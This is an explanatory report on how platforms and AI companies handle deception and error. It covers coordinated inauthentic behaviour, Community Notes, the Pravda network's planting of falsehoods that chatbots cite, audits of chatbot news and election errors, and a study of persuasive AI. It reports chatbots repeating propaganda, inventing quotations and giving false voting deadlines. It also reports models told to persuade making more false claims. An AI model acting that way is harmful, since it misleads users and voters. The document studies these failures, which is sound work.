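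The approach still seems to work now that influence operations use generative AI. Meta found AI-generated material in every network it described in the report, from profile photos to automated video production, and still identified the networks by their behaviour, technical traces and connections. But an operation that hid all of these would not appear in the report, so the report is weak evidence about how many networks Meta missed.

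### Sincere groups and lone liars

A rule against false identities does not cover people who coordinate under their own names. Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions, spread a conspiracy theory through a large network on Facebook. According to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021), the company shut down much of that network in September 2021 under a new policy for groups that cause "social harm" without breaking the rules on inauthenticity. To apply the new policy, Facebook had to judge whether the posts were harmful, which the older rule had not required.

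The boundary is also unclear for groups that break no rule on content. Campaigners may ask a thousand supporters to post the same message at noon, and the pattern of posts will resemble a fake network's. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour. Someone has to decide whether the thousand supporters are real, and AI-generated profiles with consistent photos, videos and biographies make that harder.

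The rule on coordinated behaviour also does not apply to a person who acts alone and writes under her own name that Company X was sued for fraud, knowing that it was not. Her intent is worse than that of most Querdenken members, who presumably believed what they posted. State broadcasters that publish under their own names are hard to reach under the rule because they use no false identity. Anthropic was able to ban four users who had produced material for Russian state media such as Sputnik and RT because it judged the users and what they were doing with Claude. Some of the material went out on the broadcasters' own channels, where a social network looking only for false identities would have found a genuine RT account.

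Enforcement is patchy even where the rules are clear. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies manipulation on social media, bought fake engagement to see what platforms would remove. X and YouTube removed the largest share, while Facebook, Instagram and TikTok left most of it in place. In the test's advertisement section, the centre bought 206,234 views and 17,442 fake comments for €252. Democracy Reporting International, a group that monitors elections, found 735 TikTok accounts impersonating parties or candidates in five elections in 2024 and 2025. TikTok removed 78.9% of them, about 580 accounts, but only after the group reported them.

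### Rules for honest falsehoods

Meta does not ban false statements in general. Meta's *Misinformation* explains that such a ban "would be unenforceable, as we don't have perfect access to information", and that people often exaggerate, joke or share mistaken beliefs without doing harm. Meta removes false claims mainly when they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting or a census. Outside experts help decide whether a claim is false and whether it is dangerous.

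These rules apply regardless of the poster's intent. Meta will remove the same post whether it comes from a mother who sincerely believes that vaccines cause autism or a troll who knows they do not. This resembles strict liability, although the sanction for a single post is mild. If people repeatedly share banned claims, Meta may show their posts to fewer users, limit their advertising or remove their accounts. Repetition partly serves the purpose that intent serves in a court, since a person whose posts Meta has removed five times has had five warnings.

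Meta will remove even an "unverifiable rumour", one too vague or too hard to trace for anybody to debunk, if experts think it likely to lead to violence. Its health rules are more specific and address individual claims. For example, Meta removes the claim that the polio vaccine does not work, but allows people to say that the COVID-19 vaccine does not stop infection.

Other large platforms make a similar distinction. The table's entries for YouTube, TikTok and X describe their published rules as of 2025.

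| Platform | Trigger for a false claim | Usual sanction | Trigger for deception | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Likely imminent physical harm, or interference with voting or a census | Removal | A network built on false identities | Removal of the network |
| YouTube | Certain false claims about voting or medicine that risk serious harm | Removal and a warning, then strikes; three in 90 days close the channel | Impersonation, fake engagement or a coordinated influence operation | Removal or closure of the channel |
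| TikTok | Likely significant harm to people or society | Removal, or exclusion from recommendations | A covert influence operation | Removal of the accounts |
| X | False claims that could keep people from voting; for most others, a note from users | Less reach, or a note | Fake or coordinated accounts; altered media likely to cause harm | Suspension of accounts; labels on or removal of media |

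TikTok stated outright that its rule on harmful misinformation applied regardless of the poster's intent. Intent does matter under the companies' rules on deception, where they infer it from behaviour. They also punish deception more heavily, usually removing the deceiver's account, whereas an honest person would usually lose only a post. The companies chose these rules themselves, but in the UK and the European Union they also have legal duties.

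Meta's treatment of AI-generated media falls between the two. Users must disclose when realistic video or audio has been digitally created or altered, and Meta may penalise those who do not. This rule applies whether a user forgot to disclose or hoped to fool voters. Meta may also add a label when such material carries a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

### Notes instead of fact-checkers

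Most false posts are not dangerous enough for Meta to remove. Until 2025 the company paid independent fact-checkers to review the most popular ones. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes, a system like the one X already had, in which users write the corrections. Outside the United States, Meta still worked with more than 90 fact-checking organisations as of April 2025, according to its *Our approach to misinformation*. When one of them rates a post as false, Meta adds a notice and may show the post to fewer people.

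The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* explains how a note gets published. Meta set up the Board to review its content decisions. Volunteers rate a proposed note as helpful or unhelpful, and an algorithm checks whether the people who find it helpful usually disagree. If enough of them do, the note appears under the post. This "bridging" requirement prevents one political camp from publishing notes just because it has more raters. Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, though, and a true note about a polarising claim may never get enough of it.

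Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that a Community Note does not reduce a post's reach, whereas a fact-checker's "false" rating often did. Notes can also take a long time to appear, and most people see a viral post in its first hours.

By Meta's own figures, the American programme had 1.4 million contributors after a year and a half, and more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. But the contributors had published only about 50,000 notes, or roughly 90 a day. In the European Union, Meta put fact-checking labels on 49.3 million pieces of content in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. Software can attach a fact-checker's verdict to every duplicate of a false post, while contributors have to write and rate a separate note for each one. Mündges thinks this is the main reason for the gap.

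Meta told Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, that it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the American fact-checking programme. This is hard to reconcile with the European numbers if Meta counted every labelled copy, but easier to believe if it counted each fact-check once, however many copies it applied to. In that case the doubling is real but doesn't show much about how many misleading posts carry a correction.

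Mantzarlis took posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and looked for notes on them. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had one, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. The sample consists of claims that professionals chose to check, so volunteers may have been correcting different falsehoods. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's. Even so, with coverage this low, notes on Instagram are not doing the fact-checkers' job.

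X's longer experience raises further doubts. Mündges says X publishes about 10% of proposed notes, and cites a finding that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human raters still decide which AI-written notes appear. But language models make unintended errors, so the system now relies on volunteers to catch false corrections as well as false posts.

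The Oversight Board did not evaluate how well notes had worked in the United States, because Meta had given it only a limited set of figures in confidence. Research on similar programmes gave it "serious doubts" that notes could do much about misinformation linked to harm. It was also worried about deliberate manipulation, because bridging depends on raters acting in good faith. An operator with enough fake accounts could pose as people on both sides of a dispute and have those accounts agree. The Board therefore advised Meta not to start with countries that have a history of large disinformation networks.

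In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries while continuing fact-checking. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Board urged the company to keep both. The evidence so far seems to support this. Notes can add context to posts that professionals don't have time to check, and fact-checkers can deal with copies and with claims the public is too divided to agree on.

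### How AI companies treat liars and their own errors

AI companies treat deceptive users much as Meta treats fake networks. OpenAI defines covert influence operations as attempts to manipulate opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". It bans the accounts involved, and can do so even when their posts are true. In 2026 it banned a group of Chinese users who had posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, posting links to legitimate news stories about power prices alongside their comments.

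OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in discrediting their critics, which could bias its judgement in this case. A test based on false identity offers some protection against that bias. The company had to point to VPNs, fake personas and reports on avoiding detection. An American who posted the same complaint under her own name would not have met its definition.

When the falsehood comes from the model, the companies rely mainly on warnings. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all carried a line near the text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes and users should check its answers. Users can give a bad answer a thumbs-down or report it. Getting a correction is harder than on a news site because the model has no single entry for Company X that an editor could change. The provider can block certain outputs, give the model better sources or retrain it.

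| | User who deceives | Model that errs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hidden identity or purpose, inferred from prompts and behaviour | A false answer, usually after a user notices it |
| Does truth matter? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Who has to act? | The company's investigators | Mostly the user, who is told to check |
| Usual response | A ban, and often a warning to other companies | A standing disclaimer, a feedback form and perhaps a later fix |

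Some of this difference is reasonable. Banning a deceiver stops a person who would otherwise continue, while a model that gives one wrong answer may also give millions of useful ones. But a general disclaimer is the same whether the model is likely to be right or is probably guessing, so users can't tell from it which answers to check. It also costs the provider much less than training a model to abstain.

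Bans also have limits. A banned user can open another account or switch to a model with downloadable weights, which runs on the user's own computers, where no company can monitor it. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for influence operations emphasises such models.

Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social networks have learned to do, so that researchers and other companies can follow up the leads. AI companies could keep a similar public record of serious errors, listing each false statement, roughly how many people received it, when the company learned of it and how long the fix took. Several reports that a chatbot has accused Company X of fraud also form a pattern of behaviour, and the chatbot's developer is better placed than anyone else to see it.

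## How planted falsehoods from the Pravda network reach chatbots

In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots why President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, in Ukraine. Zelensky had not banned it, and the app had never been available there. Six chatbots explained the ban as if it were real, in many cases citing a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network. The websites had spread the story as part of a propaganda campaign, while the companies behind the chatbots had no wish to mislead anyone. NewsGuard reported the test in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

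### A network with few readers

The Pravda network launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites in dozens of languages, with addresses such as NATO.news-pravda.com. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers, including 207 claims that NewsGuard identified as provably false. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network, which it called Portal Kombat, in February 2024. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

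The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles a year, or about 10,000 a day. Few people read them. One of the main English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network probably writes for machines. Programs called crawlers collect web pages for search engines and AI training, whether or not anyone reads the pages. The group called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. In support of this theory, NewsGuard cites John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

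Dougan's remark shows that a propagandist had the idea, but not that TigerWeb shared it. Viginum found that the network deliberately tries to rise in search rankings, which would help it reach people as well as chatbots. Automatic translation is cheap enough that the operators may just publish everything everywhere.

### What the audits found

NewsGuard tested the ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt was worded as if the claim were true, and the "malign" prompt was designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

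In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues ran a similar test and got a very different result. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked from Manchester and Bern, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three were about widely debunked claims, and five closely followed Pravda stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support a false claim.

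The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, counted citations instead of false answers. In ISD's *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited sources that ISD attributes to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for "malicious" ones, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

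Two audits from 2026 cover a wider range of falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

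| Test | When | Chatbots | Answers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, Pravda claims | Published March 2025 | 10 | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Published October 2025 | 4 | 300 | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
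| NewsGuard, claims in the news | January 2026 | 11 | Not stated | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 6 | 180 | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap between 34% and 5% probably comes from the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, and its headline figure does not separate them from the rest. About 151 answers repeated a falsehood, so the rate for the 300 innocent and leading prompts could be anywhere from about 0.3%, if all 150 malign prompts produced a falsehood, to 50%, if none did. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the hostile prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some users do want to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to test them, but when a user deliberately asks for a falsehood, the provider's failure is in not refusing the request.

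A small change in wording may also matter. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes the false claim that he did. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers cited a Pravda site (*References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, 2025). By then, though, NewsGuard had published its debunking of the story, and the chatbots may have found it. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal retest of this claim and one other, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both and linked to fact-checkers.

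NewsGuard also scored answers more strictly. It counted a repeated claim as misinformation even if the chatbot urged caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. About ten of the answers in their study treated Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting those as failures would raise the study's failure rate only from 5% to about 7%, so scoring explains less of the gap than the prompts do. The choice of chatbots may explain some of the rest. NewsGuard included smaller products such as You.com and Inflection's Pi, and did not publish a score for each chatbot.

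NPR's experiment is the best guide to what ordinary users now see when they ask about fresh state propaganda, because it used no malign prompts and tested claims that were at most about seven months old. Its scoring was strict, though. Meta AI treated a forged video as a genuine report by the French magazine Le Point and included a caveat about its authenticity only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count that as a debunking, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before then.

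### Training data or live search

A planted page can influence a chatbot in two ways. A provider may include the page in a model's training text, which makes the model more likely to repeat the false claim. Or the chatbot may find the page through a search engine while answering a question and base its answer on it. The effect of training could last until the provider retrains the model, while the effect of search ends when the search engine stops returning the page.

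The evidence that chatbots find Pravda articles through live search is much better. One chatbot told NewsGuard that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, citing a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March. That is far too soon for a company to have trained a model on the article and released it, so the chatbot must have found the page by searching. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found about 130 disinformation sources in chatbots' answers about Russia and Ukraine. Roughly 75% were tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda, although most sources the chatbots cited in the study were highly credible.

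Pravda's falsehoods could plausibly reach chatbots through training data, but this is unproven. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes on X, so the network's claims can spread to pages that a developer would normally trust. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state-controlled news had greatly increased its share of English-language web crawls over a decade. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. If so, large numbers of false articles might make those answers worse. To test this, researchers would have to ask chatbots about Pravda's claims with search switched off, which these audits did not do.

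Some developers take precautions anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data.

### Data voids and deliberate seeding

A data void is a query on which few reliable pages exist. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen. Russian state media reported that a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025 had killed Hansen, whom they described as a Danish pilot and F-16 instructor. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor. The name had previously appeared online only in connection with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a search for it turned up little except the false story, which several chatbots repeated.

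Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids explain Pravda's appearances in chatbot answers better than grooming does. If grooming worked, they argue, chatbots would cite the network on all kinds of questions. In their test, chatbots cited Pravda sites in 20 of the 160 answers about obscure stories, 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims.

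This is good evidence that flooding the web does not work where reliable sources exist. It is weaker evidence about the operators' intentions, because a deliberate campaign that succeeded only where it had no competition would produce the same pattern. The academics reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But the operators of a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day can expect some of them to land in data voids by chance. Sadeghi, of NewsGuard, explains seeding through data voids, and a commentary in Ridl, an online journal about Russia, also concludes that the two sets of findings are compatible.

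Data voids are larger in some languages than in others. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the difference mainly to the sources and systems available in each language. ISD found little difference among English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which all have plenty of independent news.

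A chatbot can give a false answer about a planted story without drawing on the planted page. Alyukov and colleagues' percentages imply that Gemini produced 14 of their 21 false answers, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini's answers also varied more when the researchers repeated a question, as one would expect if it was sometimes guessing. But the researchers point out that several chatbots made the same errors and that none invented web addresses, which suggests a common source. If an answer has no citation, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the model found the lie, guessed, or repeated the premise of a leading question.

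### Who is responsible for the Truth Social story?

TigerWeb, the operator, is the easiest to blame because it runs propaganda sites that pose as independent news outlets. Its staff may not have known that this particular story was false, since a company that copies 10,000 articles a day may read very few of them. The European Union avoided this problem when it sanctioned TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) lists him because the company runs a network spreading pro-Russian content and because he takes part in "coordinated information manipulation". The Council did not have to prove that any article was false, just as Meta does not when it removes a network for coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

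The provider did not intend the falsehood, but its system selected the page and restated the claim. Viginum had exposed the network more than a year before NewsGuard's audit, so a provider whose chatbot cited one of the network's known sites as an ordinary news source in March 2025 looks negligent. It is harder to blame a provider for missing a copy on an unfamiliar site. In ISD's test, for example, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani website had reposted.

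In NPR's experiment, chatbots failed to challenge falsehoods less often than ordinary search results did. Providers can reasonably cite this against the claim that chatbots are unusually careless, but it does not excuse an error that a provider knows about. When NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, those questions stopped producing summaries. A provider can therefore often prevent a specific error quickly once it knows about it.

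The user who asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social put the falsehood into the question, but she had probably heard it somewhere and believed it. Calling that negligent would be harsh. She is more open to blame if she publishes the answer without looking at its sources, and a user who wrote a malign prompt is as much a deceiver as the network's operator.

A test of intent therefore covers the operator and the malicious user but not the provider. A test of scale gives inconsistent results for the operator, which publishes a huge number of articles but has very few readers. It suits the largest chatbot companies better, but outsiders cannot see how many people received the false answer.

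Verifiability works well as a test for the Truth Social claim, because the company could confirm that its app had never been available in Ukraine. Jepp Hansen's existence could also be checked, but NewsGuard had to email the Danish military to do it. A rule based on verifiability would have to specify whether a provider must only look for existing evidence or must also obtain new evidence. Obtaining new evidence would be very expensive for a service that answers millions of questions.

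### Which remedies reach whom

Sanctions affect only the network's operator and don't correct chatbots' answers. According to *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they freeze the listed parties' assets, forbid anyone to provide them with funds, and bar listed individuals from entering the EU. These measures may do little to a company in Crimea with no property in Europe. Maristany de las Casas wants the European Commission to clarify how its sanctions on state media apply when a chatbot cites those outlets.

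Source ranking puts the burden on the provider, which can block known propaganda sites, place them below better sources or label them. Blocking is easy but doesn't keep out every false claim. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same narratives from other propaganda sources, as Sadeghi reports. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells AI developers a service that tracks such claims and sites. The conclusion is still plausible, since Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere. Blocking every Russian outlet would also make it harder to answer a user who wants to know what Russian media are reporting, a problem that labels avoid.

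Abstention can help more than better ranking in a data void, where there are no good sources to rank first. A chatbot could answer that it had found the story of the Danish pilot only in Russian state media and could not confirm it. This requires the provider to judge the quality of the sources but not the truth of the claim. In ISD's test, Gemini sometimes went further and refused to answer biased or malicious questions. But one of the malicious questions was a request for examples of forced conscription in Ukraine, which is a legitimate subject for a journalist.

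The audits do little to encourage abstention. NewsGuard recorded "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a failure to refute the claim, and NPR's scoring required a direct and accurate answer at the start. A provider that wants a good score therefore has a reason to make its chatbot commit to an answer, as it does with knowledge tests that give no credit for "I don't know". This applies even to a question like the one about Jepp Hansen, where the only pages the chatbot can find are the planted ones.

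## What studies measure about the harm of errors and of campaigns

An audit that counts false answers does not measure harm, because a falsehood usually hurts someone only if a person comes across it, believes it and acts on it. A false report of a lawsuit can lead a bank to deny Company X a loan, whether a rival or a chatbot made it up. Intent could still predict harm indirectly, because a rival will choose a damaging claim, repeat it and aim it at the bank, whereas a chatbot's error may concern something minor, such as the year the company was founded.

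### Which falsehoods could do harm

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) combines deliberate fakes and chatbot errors in one dataset of 112 false items that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined between January 2025 and March 2026. The items include faked videos of politicians, fabricated audio and false statements by chatbots. The researchers judged that 46 of them (41%) could cause or contribute to substantial harm, such as a riot, a financial loss or damage to someone's health, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so.

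They gave four reasons for the low ratings. Seventeen items were only narrowly inaccurate, 19 were about something unimportant, and too few people believed another 24. For the remaining six, the people who believed the claim lacked the means or the motivation to act on it. None of these reasons depends on who made the item or why, so bad medical advice from a chatbot could get a higher rating than a malicious fake video that convinces nobody.

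These are judgements about potential harm, and fact-checkers tend to choose claims that could affect people's lives, so the share of harmful items among all AI falsehoods is probably lower than 41%. AI's involvement was also certain in only 33 of the 112 items. The ratings do show a problem for any remedy based on compensation, because the researchers identified 39 possible outcomes that would affect a large part of society and only one that would affect a specific person. Company X can sue over its lost loan, but it is unclear who could sue over a slight loss of public trust in the police.

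### Errors in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, provides some of the broadest evidence on unintended errors. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

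Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they separated opinion from fact. They also checked whether an assistant had added a slant to a broadcaster's reporting. They found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of the answers. The BBC/EBU toolkit for AI developers defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

That figure is much higher than the rate of factual errors, since only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and an answer can be true even if its link leads to the wrong page.

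| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of their answers. Gemini's poor overall result therefore came mostly from bad sourcing.

Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, three of the assistants still named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other errors could have had practical consequences. One Perplexity answer described surrogacy as illegal in Czechia, where the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. Another, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, contained two invented quotations and an altered one. Of the 1,053 answers with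 direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them.

The assistants did worst on fast-changing news. 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, which included some that individual broadcasters had added.

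The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, in which 51% of answers had a significant issue. In the 2025 round, the share for the BBC's own questions fell to 37%. The improvement may have been larger than this, because the first round used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones. Companies have replaced these models several times since, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to today's assistants. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, and their own journalists graded the answers.

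The study measured how often answers could mislead people, but not how often they did. It cites surveys that give limited evidence of how many people might be misled. About 7% of people across 48 countries used AI assistants for news each week, and just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Some errors, such as saying that Francis is still pope, will probably do no harm, but a wrong answer about surrogacy in Prague could lead a couple planning one there to make an expensive mistake.

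### Wrong answers about elections

Errors about elections can do harm that a later correction does not undo. After Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race in July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gave users false information that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. The error was unintended, but it spread as widely as many deliberate campaigns do because people shared it. The chief election officials of five states complained to Elon Musk, X's owner, that posts repeating the error had reached millions of people and that it had gone uncorrected for more than a week. X then had Grok direct people with election questions to Vote.gov, an official website.

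The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers before the parliamentary election of October 2025. In more than half of the cases, they recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever views the supposed voter held. A standard based on verifiability would cover the claim that a party is closest to a voter's views, which can be checked against the parties' programmes, but not a recommendation to vote for that party, which is advice and can't be false. Digital Watch's *When language models fabricate truth* describes a clearer error, in which a chatbot attributed statements about Ukraine to the wrong Dutch party.

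None of this evidence shows how many people voted differently or stayed home. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many people saw each wrong answer and how much it influenced them.

### Exposure times effect

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated both quantities for links about COVID-19 vaccines. Their basic calculation is

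total impact = the sum, over all links, of (number of views × effect of one view)

To measure the effect of seeing a headline, the researchers ran survey experiments with 18,725 participants in total and recorded how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers used these results and a machine-learning model to predict the effects of all 13,206 vaccine-related links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccine rollout. They then combined each prediction with Facebook's count of how many people had seen the link.

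MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that links about COVID-19 vaccines received 2.7 billion views on the platform. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than the others, but they received only 0.3% of the views. According to CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota, flagged links lowered intentions to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

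The flagged links had about 8 million views among some 233 million American users, or one view for every 29 people. To produce an average fall of 0.05 points, each view must have lowered the viewer's intention by about 1.4 points. The most viewed link of all, a Chicago Tribune article, had 54.9 million views. Its headline was about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. If each view had lowered intention by only 0.2 points, this headline would have done as much damage as all the flagged links together.

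The doctor had died, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain, so a rule against verifiable falsehoods would not have covered the headline. Neither would a rule against deliberate deception, since the newspaper presumably wanted readers and had no plan to discourage vaccination. A rule based on scale would have covered the headline, but it would also cover accurate reporting on a vaccine's side effects, which the public needs.

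The estimate assumes that a headline affects someone scrolling through Facebook about as much as it affects someone taking a survey, and that the results for 130 headlines hold for thousands of others. Adding up the views also assumes that a person's tenth sceptical headline has as much effect as the first. If the effect wears off, the calculation exaggerates the impact of unflagged links more than that of flagged ones, because people saw more of them. Still, the average user saw only about a dozen vaccine-related links in the period, so this is unlikely to explain a 46-fold difference. The largest assumption is that changes in intentions lead to changes in behaviour. The researchers' estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the sceptical content depends on it, and MIT Sloan calls that analysis exploratory.

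Flagging can also reduce a post's reach, so the flagged links may have had few views partly because the policy worked. The 46-fold difference therefore does not show that Facebook could safely have left them unflagged. It also is not a comparison of lies with honest mistakes, because fact-checkers flag a post for being false, and many of the people who posted flagged links may have believed them.

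### Persuasion that lowers accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied falsehoods that arise when someone wants to persuade people but has not asked a model for anything false. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

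The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Another language model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Its scores on a sample of claims agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

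Changes to training often had a similar effect.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
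| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The last row is the only one in which the model, Llama 3.1-405B, was told to make false claims. The instruction made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones when they accounted for the total number of claims. They see this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. The evidence is limited because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which makes it a weak test of whether lies persuade.

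Making a chatbot more persuasive can produce many more false claims as a by-product. Across their experiments, the researchers found an average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive methods would make 22.1 such claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The number of false claims per conversation would rise from about one to between six and seven.

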